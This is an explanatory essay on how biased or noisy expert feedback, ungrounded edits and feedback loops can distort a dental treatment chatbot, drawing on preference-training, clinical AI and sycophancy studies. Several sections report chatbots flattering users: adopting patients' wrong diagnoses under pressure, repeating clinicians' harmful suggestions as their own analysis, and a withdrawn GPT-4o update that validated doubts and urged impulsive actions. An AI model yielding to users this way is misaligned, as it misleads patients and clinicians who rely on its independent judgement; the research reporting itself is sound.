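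Prescription records can look worse. *Assessment of antibiotic prescribing patterns and antimicrobial resistance awareness among dentists* (Ghodela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,844 dental prescriptions in Varanasi, India. Of 434 patients with irreversible pulpitis, in which the pulp is too inflamed to recover, 318 (73.3%) received antibiotics. None of the 155 patients with the milder, reversible form did, so these dentists were not prescribing at random. *Antibiotic Prescribing in Dental Medicine* similarly describes an audit in Wales from 2012 to 2015, which found that 62.8% of dental patients given antibiotics had no signs of infection.

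Ghodela and colleagues also interviewed 30 dentists, and their accounts explain how dentists come to share an error. One had received no proper training in prescribing antibiotics and followed what senior colleagues prescribed or drug company representatives suggested, until it became routine. Others feared complications or had patients who expected a tablet.

Some of the dentists argued that foreign guidelines don't suit Indian patients, who may come late or be unable to return. If so, the antibiotic prescriptions would reflect a legitimate local difference rather than bias. The argument has some merit for infections that could spread before the next visit. It is weak for pulpitis, because antibiotics don't relieve the pain, no matter how long the patient has to wait for a dentist.

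Prescribing habits are hard to change. *Appropriateness of antibiotic prescribing in dental practice* reports that a dental emergency department in Marseille gave its dentists individual feedback and workshops in 2025. The share of appropriate antibiotic decisions rose from 71.9% to 77.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each audit lasted only two weeks, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

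### When a majority vote helps

The usual way to settle disagreement is to ask several reviewers and take the majority view, as Lyu and colleagues did with three physicians for each pair of answers. This works well if the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If reviewers each err independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Exactly two err in 9.6% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), and all three err in 0.8% (0.2³). With five reviewers, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

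If a shared habit makes each reviewer wrong 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, a majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time, making the vote less reliable than a single reviewer. At the Varanasi rate of 73.3%, a majority of five would endorse the unnecessary antibiotic 88% of the time.

Real sets of questions mix the two situations. Suppose reviewers err 60% of the time on the fifth of questions that trigger the habit, and 10% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is still 20%, but a majority of five now errs on 14% of questions instead of 5.8%. Nine reviewers do slightly worse than five. A very large panel would get nearly every habit-triggering question wrong and nearly everything else right, which brings the error rate back to about 20%. Most of its members would agree on every question, so the panel would also look reassuringly united.

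A panel's makeup can therefore matter more than its size. If 26.9% of general dentists prescribe antibiotics for pulpitis, most members of a random panel of five general dentists will prescribe them about 12% of the time. For endodontists, 5.1% of whom prescribe them, the figure is about 0.1%.

Majority voting also discards reasonable disagreement. If three dentists prefer a root canal and two prefer extraction, recording "root canal" as the correct answer marks two defensible opinions as mistakes. Such splits are common. In Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's study, the three orthodontists were unanimous on fewer than half of the scenarios. Keeping the full vote count takes no extra work and lets the developer treat a three-to-two split differently from a unanimous verdict.

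### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A simple majority vote counts a careful specialist and a careless beginner equally. Reviewers can instead be given weights based on their estimated error rates, and the answer with the greater total weight is chosen. For a yes-or-no question, if errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a reviewer with error rate e is ln((1 − e) ÷ e), which is large for a reliable reviewer and zero for one who is right half the time.

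Suppose dentist A is wrong 5% of the time and dentists B and C are each wrong 30% of the time. A's weight is 2.94, and B and C have 0.85 each. The weighted vote always follows A, because A's weight is more than B's and C's combined, so it is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 11% for a simple majority.

Estimating the error rates is the difficult part. If the developer has questions with known answers, it can use them to test each reviewer. Otherwise, the usual approach is to start with the majority verdicts, score each reviewer by how often they agree with those verdicts, recalculate the verdicts using the scores as weights, and repeat until the weights settle. This can identify a careless reviewer without an answer key, because independent mistakes rarely match anyone else's.

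It fails when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose five dentists review 100 answers, 20 of which wrongly recommend antibiotics for toothache. Four of the dentists habitually prescribe antibiotics for toothache themselves and approve all 20, while the fifth follows the guideline and rejects them. On the other 80 answers, each dentist independently makes mistakes 10% of the time.

| | Actually right | Matches the majority | Weight |
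|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who share the habit | 72% | about 92% | 2.44 |
| The dentist who follows the guideline | 92% | about 72% | 0.94 |

The procedure gives the best reviewer the lowest weight. Repeating it doesn't help, because the new verdicts favour the habit even more strongly. A developer who then dropped that reviewer as unreliable would remove the only sign that anything was wrong.

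Test questions with answers from outside the panel avoid this, but only for the subjects they cover. A dentist who scores well on questions about knocked-out teeth may still prescribe antibiotics by habit, so a single overall weight could give that bad habit extra influence. Separate weights for each subject would be safer, but they require enough test questions in every subject to distinguish skill from luck. With ten questions, a dentist who errs 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of a perfect score.

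## How faulty feedback produces faulty advice

Some mistakes will reach the chatbot however a developer combines practitioners' votes, and a few errors in the same direction can do more damage than many in different directions. A correction that is right for the patient can also teach the model something false. A clinician's wrong suggestion during a conversation can lead a chatbot to give wrong advice, even if the model is never trained on it.

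### Random mistakes shrink a preference

Suppose 90% of dentists prefer answer A, which recommends treating an inflamed pulp, to answer B, which recommends amoxicillin. Suppose also that one in five choices is recorded the wrong way round because people misread the screen or click the wrong button. The data would then show 74% preferring A, made up of the 72% who prefer A and are recorded correctly (0.9 × 0.8) and the 2% who prefer B but are recorded as preferring A (0.1 × 0.2).

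Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap falls from ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26), or 1.05, but A still has the higher reward. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a true preference p into ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). This value stays on the same side of one half as p as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

The smaller gap still leads to worse advice. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, a chatbot trained on the flipped data will choose amoxicillin over treatment 26% of the time instead of 10%. The problem is worst when the true preference is slight. A true preference of 55% appears as 53%, so a developer would need about 1,070 comparisons to tell it from a tie, compared with 380 with clean labels.

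Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. When good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, preference training can produce a model that makes almost no errors, even if many of the preference labels are randomly flipped. When the answers are harder to tell apart, the number of examples needed rises steeply.

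### Mistakes in one direction can reverse it

In another example, 200 of 1,000 comparisons concern antibiotics for toothache. Dentists who followed the guideline would choose the answer without antibiotics in 180 of the 200, but a prescribing habit reverses 120 of those choices. The dentists now choose the right answer in only 60 of the 200 comparisons, or 30%, so the reward gap is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or −0.85. The chatbot learns to recommend antibiotics, even though only 12% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, fewer than in the random example.

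*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same contrast. Neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random corruption, but a reward model is likely to learn errors that consistently favor one direction, because it is trained to predict what raters chose.

Feedback can be biased in ways that have nothing to do with medicine. In one experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped labels so that shorter answers looked better. Busy dentists might introduce the same bias by favouring short answers, and the chatbot could learn to leave out the warning about swelling that makes it hard to swallow.

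### Training methods that resist wrong labels

If a developer knows the flip rate, the arithmetic can run backwards. Subtracting ε from the observed preference and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, which is the original 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for preference training, called robust DPO:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

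At a flip rate of 50% the formula divides by zero, since the labels contain no information.

This correction assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong. Applying the overall 12% error rate to the antibiotic comparisons would change the observed 30% to (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ 0.76, or 24%, which is further from the true 90%.

The flip rate is also hard to know. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that it is between 5% and 20% in most real data, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. The latter also notes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous questions, which contradicts the assumption that the rate is uniform.

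Newer methods assess each comparison separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is right, is flipped or should be a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, ½ ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The weight stays at 1 unless the ranking from the model being trained clearly conflicts with the label, and it falls as the conflict grows.

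Luo and colleagues tested these methods on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 non-dental comparisons, some of which they flipped at random. A separate reward model then compared the language model's answers with those it gave when trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. A win rate of 50% means the two sets of answers were rated equally good.

| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
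|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods held up well even though the reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels. The weights also flagged 11% to 13% of the sound labels, and at most half of the flags were correct, so a developer could not use the flags as a list of dentists' mistakes. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage must come from something other than handling flipped labels, perhaps from handling errors already in the data.

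Collecting only one vote per comparison also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and sound labels were equally common, even a detector given the true preference would misclassify 10% of labels when that preference was 90%, and 45% when it was 55%. A second dentist's opinion would add information that the first does not contain.

Mistakes in one direction remain the hardest to correct. The reliability weights depend on a first round of ordinary training being roughly right, and Luo and colleagues warn that flips tied to some feature of the answers can prevent this. In their simulations, the method cut the error of ordinary training by 40% when flips were random, but by only 21% when they followed a feature. They did not test such flips on the language model. If most reviewers shared a prescribing habit, the method could fail, as weighting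 reviewers by their agreement with the majority does.

### Edits based on facts the model never had

Ungrounded edits cause a different problem, because they can teach the chatbot to invent findings even when the clinician is right. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with pain on biting, the dentist looks at the tooth, sees a crack in 30 cases and adds "the tooth is cracked" to the chatbot's draft. The chatbot has received only the written notes, which look the same for all 100 patients, so the best it can do in training is to give the phrase a probability of 30%. If cracks are as common among the next 100 such patients, the chatbot will report about 30, of which only about nine will be real. The other 21 or so patients will have an invented crack in their notes, even though all 30 of the dentist's corrections were true.

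Jeong and colleagues estimated that over 45% of edited notes contain such edits. They had a language model check the notes, and it flagged 57% of them. One of the researchers reviewed 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. With only 20 notes reviewed, the uncertainty in that 80% alone means the result could range from about 33% to 52%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits the model missed.

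The scribe's records are private, so the team built its training data from 5,821 public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of each hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The edits are semi-synthetic because the clinical content is real but the editing is simulated. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable.

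Training on the unfiltered edits made the summaries more like clinicians' own but less faithful to the patients' notes. The first measure below is the overlap in medical terms with the clinician's summary, from 0 to 1. The second is a score for factual accuracy against the notes, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Overlap with clinician's summary | Accuracy against the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
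| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that the training had worked.

Jeong and colleagues' filter kept much of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries for ten patients with those of the untrained models. They judged the model trained on raw edits less well grounded than the untrained one in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded in nine.

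The filter's labels for whether an edit was grounded matched clinicians' in 78% of cases for one model's summaries. Its labels for whether an edit reflected one clinician's personal preference matched in only 52%, though the clinicians often disagreed with one another about this as well. Some edits may have looked ungrounded only because the public records were incomplete.

The study concerned summaries rather than treatment advice, but the danger should apply to any chatbot that learns from edits by people who can see the patient. Dentists rely heavily on X-rays and on what they see in the mouth, so they probably make many edits of this kind.

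### When a clinician's suggestion becomes the chatbot's answer

A wrong suggestion can affect advice immediately if a clinician types it into the conversation. In content steering, a model incorporates a clinician's suggestions into an answer that it presents as its own analysis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this by testing eight models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants, on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

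Each variant listed possible diagnoses and next steps for each case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading input. To create the misleading input, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

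The models still copied from the expert. After expert input, the share of answers that included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and every variant improved. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying.

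Misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly at all for the two Gemini 3 Pro variants. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the wide range suggests that developers should test the particular model they use.

Doctors also rated how much harm the misleading next steps could do. The table shows how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged over the 21 variants.

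| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The gap between the columns suggests running the model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appear in most runs. Lopez and colleagues calculate that this would cut repetition of potentially lethal suggestions by 83.5%. However, a doctor who asks once sees the output of only one run. A suggestion that appears in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20, so the first column overstates the risk of a single answer and therefore the benefit of the filter.

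The filter prevents some errors of commission, but it also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful next steps. Those removals are errors of omission, which already accounted for most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

To warn the model that a clinician's input might be wrong, the researchers put words such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the input, told the model that its user was inexperienced, or did both. Across three models, the share of severely harmful suggestions repeated in most runs fell from 7.7% to 0.5% on average. All three approaches recovered the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 had lost to misleading input, and all three models kept the benefit of expert input. However, the warnings did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous advice. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially lethal suggestions at least once without the warnings and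 between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

A clinician can also ask for the chatbot's view before giving their own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. This keeps the clinician's view from influencing the chatbot's first answer, but the chatbot may still change that answer if the two then disagree.

The researchers had a simulated clinician argue with the models about their diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 without extended reasoning did so 46% of the time, but it accepted 86% of valid corrections. With more reasoning, it gave up 6% of its correct diagnoses but accepted only 26% of valid corrections.

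Which version is safer depends on how often the clinician is right. If exactly one side is right in each disagreement, these figures imply that the more compliant version of GPT-5 will end up right more often than the other when the clinician is right at least 40% of the time. A specialist might therefore do better with the more compliant version, and a trainee with the less compliant one.

### Patients who insist

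Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It overlaps with content steering, but sycophantic agreement is usually visible, whereas with content steering a clinician may not notice that the model is repeating their own idea as independent analysis.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases written in the first person. In each conversation, a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. For close alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular chatbots at the time. Gemma 3, an older model, accepted invented diseases half the time, while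 Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Counting only the times a chatbot agrees with a patient's suggested diagnosis understates the problem. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, chatbots still changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. On the exam-style cases, pressure towards a close alternative lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points even for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Medical fine-tuning seemed to help, since a medical version of Gemma changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of the cases with a close alternative, compared with 79.2% for the original.

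The study suggests that someone with toothache who keeps asking for antibiotics may eventually get a chatbot to recommend them. The simulated patients did use more clinical language than most real ones would, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

Claims of authority can have a similar effect. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under rising pressure, including a claim that a doctor had already verified a detail in the patient's record. Larger models resisted much better than small ones, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

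Manoranjan and colleagues also describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make his condition worse. He refused the treatment, even though two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited contradicted its account. By the time he agreed to treatment, it was too late, and he died of the cancer. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted treatment without the chatbot.

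### Feedback from the wrong people, or from careless ones

Chatbots readily agree with users partly because of the people whose ratings train them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tried to please users by validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, among other things. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

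These users were rating their own conversations, often before they could know whether the advice had worked. Patients who rate a dental chatbot would be in the same position. Someone who hopes to avoid an extraction may well give a high rating to advice that it can wait.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a large change in a chatbot's behaviour. In a simplified version of their model, every agreeing answer has one reward and every correcting answer another. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(reward gap/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. If raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief 53% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.12, but with β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise 3.3-fold. A chatbot that endorsed the false belief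 in 20% of its answers before training would do so in 45% afterwards.

If the chatbot had endorsed the belief in only 1% of answers, the figure would rise to about 3%. Slightly biased feedback therefore does the most damage where the chatbot was already unsure. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This penalty does not remove the sycophancy already in the original model, and developers must identify false beliefs before they can penalise agreement with them.

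Careless feedback can also be dangerous, because its errors are not necessarily random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report non-random errors in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

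The less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Age, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen reviewers in advance.

These people were not rating clinical advice, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model. A consistent rater can also be wrong. A hurried dentist who approves everything would pass a consistency test, as would one who always prescribes amoxicillin for an inflamed pulp.

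### What each fault might look like in a dental chatbot

The following examples are illustrations, not findings.

A chatbot trained on votes, some of them randomly flipped, usually recommends treating an inflamed pulp but occasionally recommends amoxicillin for the same description. Asking again often produces the right answer. Its advice is least reliable when two treatments are almost equally good, such as repairing or replacing an old filling.

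If the reviewers who gave the chatbot feedback shared a bad habit of prescribing amoxicillin, the chatbot recommends it nearly every time, however the dentist words the question. Asking again therefore doesn't expose the error, and the chatbot's good answers about fillings and gum disease make the bad recommendation more believable.

A dentist tells a chatbot only that a molar hurts when the patient bites, and attaches no X-ray. If the chatbot was trained on edits that added details unsupported by the information it was given, it may reply that the molar "has a crack extending below the gum". A dentist who assumes that this detail came from the patient's record may extract the tooth unnecessarily.

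A chatbot's advice can depend on whether the dentist states an opinion. For example, one dentist describes pain in an upper back tooth and adds, "I think it's sinusitis." The chatbot lists sinusitis first and suggests waiting. Another dentist enters the same findings without an opinion, and the chatbot recommends testing whether the pulp is alive. The first dentist treats the answer as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats what the dentist already thought.

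An unrepresentative panel might consist entirely of endodontists, who specialize in saving teeth. The chatbot then learns to recommend a root canal and crown for badly broken molars, even when the patient has asked for the cheapest lasting solution. If the panel also rushes and approves any answer that looks thorough, the chatbot may learn to write longer treatment plans without checking whether the tooth can be saved.

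## When the chatbot shapes the feedback it learns from

Once dentists use a chatbot every day, its advice affects the treatments they choose, the notes they sign and the ratings they give. If the developer trains or tests the next version on this material, the result is a feedback loop in which some of what looks like expert judgement repeats the old version's answers.

### Loops and ordinary correction

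Ordinary improvement is also a loop, from answer to correction to new version, but the source of the correction matters. When a dentist tests the pulp and then rejects amoxicillin, the decision adds information that the chatbot's answer did not influence. If the dentist prescribes amoxicillin because the chatbot recommended it, the record adds no information but looks like independent confirmation.

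*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop. In a model feedback loop, the training or test data depend on decisions that people made using earlier predictions, as with the amoxicillin. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision also changes what happens to the patient. If a chatbot wrongly calls a cracked molar hopeless and the dentist extracts it, the record will show a lost tooth, and the next version will learn to predict that similar teeth will be lost.

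The two processes can occur in one project. Many of the comments on Hyperscribe, the system that drafts chart entries, were ordinary corrections, because the clinicians had been at the visit and knew what was said. Hyperscribe's outputs could more easily have influenced the test rubrics. Shah and colleagues had clinicians read the transcript and the patient's history, then examine three to five of the outputs before writing the criteria. If every output left out the same thing, a clinician might have left it out of the rubric too.

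### A simple model of a loop

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 20% of cases. Clinicians adopt its answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. In the other 10% of cases they decide alone and are wrong 10% of the time. The developer treats the recorded decisions as correct, and the next version makes errors at the same rate as the records. Each version's error rate then follows from the one before:

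new error = 0.9 × old error + 0.1 × 0.10

The first cycle gives 0.18 + 0.01, or 19%. The table also shows how often each version agrees with the records made while it was in use, assuming each question has only two possible answers.

| Version | Actual error | Agreement with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0% | 97.4% |
| After 1 cycle | 19.0% | 97.5% |
| After 5 cycles | 15.9% | 97.7% |
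| After 10 cycles | 13.5% | 97.9% |

If the clinicians had decided every case alone, the next version's error rate would have dropped to 10%. Because they copied 90% of their decisions from the chatbot, its error rate is still above 10% after ten rounds of retraining on those decisions. The developer would see little cause for concern, because a chatbot that is right 80% of the time looks 97% accurate when tested against the clinicians' records. Even if each case had many possible answers, agreement could not fall below 90%, because the copied decisions always match the chatbot's.

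The results depend heavily on the assumptions, including how selectively clinicians adopt the chatbot's answers. If they adopt 95% of the right answers but only 70% of the wrong ones, the error rate after one cycle falls to 15% instead of 19%, even though overall adoption is still 90%.

If clinicians lose skill and their own error rate rises to 30%, the chatbot's error rate rises to 21%. If clinicians keep their skill but each round of training introduces new mistakes in 2% of cases, the chatbot's error rate gradually rises towards 30%.

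The model also assumes that the new version reproduces the mixture of answers in the records. If it instead always gave the most common recorded answer, the loop would never correct an original version that recommended amoxicillin for every inflamed pulp. About 91% of the records would contain that mistake, and the next version would repeat it every time.

### Retraining on influenced records

Most of the evidence comes from simulations of hospital risk models, which predict a single event such as death. Applying this evidence to chatbots that recommend treatment is an extrapolation, but both kinds of system can influence the records used to retrain them.

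Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used data from about 31,000 intensive care stays. They assumed that when a model wrongly predicted death, doctors might switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient would die. The false prediction would then enter the next training set as a correct one. The model's rate of false alarms grew with repeated updates when doctors trusted it completely, and grew more slowly when they sometimes relied on their own judgement.

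A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), did not show the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In one experiment the AUC stayed stable while false alarms rose, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but labelled more of them as likely to die. The study also found that updating the model gave better results than leaving it alone when there was no loop, but worse results when there was one.

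A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), found that keeping the original training data gave some protection. Frequent updates did more damage when developers discarded old records as new ones arrived. Techniques for spotting wrong labels were little help, since labels that came from the model's errors matched its own predictions. The simulations assumed that every false alarm was recorded as a real case, so they describe a worst case.

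A feedback loop can also make a good model look bad. If a model correctly predicts a death and doctors prevent it, the patient is recorded as a survivor, and a model retrained on that record may rate similar patients as low risk. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use of predictive models across 130,000 intensive care admissions. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, so that it still caught nine in ten deaths, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors correctly left unflagged) after one retraining. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% when it was built after a kidney injury model was already in use. Advice from a competitor's product in the same clinic could therefore affect a dental chatbot.

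Evidence from real use is limited but suggests a smaller effect. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) studied CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and chart review. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next. When the researchers used these findings to simulate retraining, each round changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. A chatbot whose advice clinicians nearly always follow would probably contaminate records more than these alerts, because clinicians rejected about a third of them.

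The problem also arises outside hospitals. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how Scottish researchers developing a new score for the risk of emergency admission had to consider that family doctors could already see the old score and act on it.

A feedback loop can strengthen a model's bias even as its accuracy rises. In a non-medical experiment, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly added images to a training set, with a model supplying either 50% or 80% of the new labels. Over 90 rounds, average accuracy improved by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold. But the models' existing tendency to label too many images as dogs also grew stronger. A dental chatbot could likewise improve on most questions while a habit of recommending antibiotics became stronger.

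### AI-written text in health records

Chatbots and scribes also write some of the records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what could happen if models learned only from such records. They trained a model on real reports of 9,781 chest X-rays, had it write new reports, trained a fresh copy on those, and repeated the process for four generations. They gave every generation the real X-rays.

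The reports became nearly identical, and their vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. The share that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The added errors were mainly omissions, as the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. The general decline is better supported than the figure for any one condition, because some of the detailed results conflict. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, while in another, the last model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images.

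A health service would be unlikely to train a model solely on unreviewed machine text. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, He and colleagues mixed real reports with the machine-written ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. It reached 211.5 with no real reports, 8.2 when a quarter of the reports were real, and 6.2 when three-quarters were. But a quarter was not enough to preserve the vocabulary, and the researchers suggest that at least half to three-quarters may be necessary. Adding more machine-written reports raised perplexity.

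Clinicians' edits should slow this kind of decline, but they vary widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of an AI scribe, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the 960 notes measured and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In an emergency department, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. But *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that editing was heaviest in the assessment and plan, the section most relevant to treatment advice.

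A low editing rate is hard to interpret, because clinicians may make few changes either when a draft is good or when they are rushed. Review can reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. But omissions are harder to spot than false statements, so the errors that reviewers miss, and that enter the next training set, may be mostly missing facts.

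He et al. argue that busy clinicians would let fluent but unsafe text through. Their test doesn't show this, since the two physicians who edited the later generations' discharge summaries rewrote 87.6% of the content on average. But those physicians had been asked to correct the summaries, and the text was very poor. A draft whose only error was a missing allergy would be a harder test.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

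Ratings can create a feedback loop even when nobody acts on the advice. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Before the release, it also tested the update with a small number of users, partly using the same kind of ratings, and they liked it. An update trained partly to earn approval was likely to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers were better.

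Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It first changed the model's standing instructions, and shortly afterwards withdrew the update completely.

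OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial separately. It said the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. The company has not published an experiment that removes the ratings and keeps the other changes, so how much they contributed is unknown. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good.

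A dental developer could easily repeat the mistake by training a chatbot on dentists' approval and then comparing versions by how often dentists approve.

### Loss of clinical skill

Clinicians can correct a chatbot only if they can still judge cases without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in just one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

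The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. But nobody assigned patients at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

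Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from choosing a treatment, so it is unclear whether dentists who use chatbots will become any worse at planning treatment. If they do, the chatbot would also make more errors in the simple model, because its error rate drifts towards that of clinicians deciding alone.

### Safeguards

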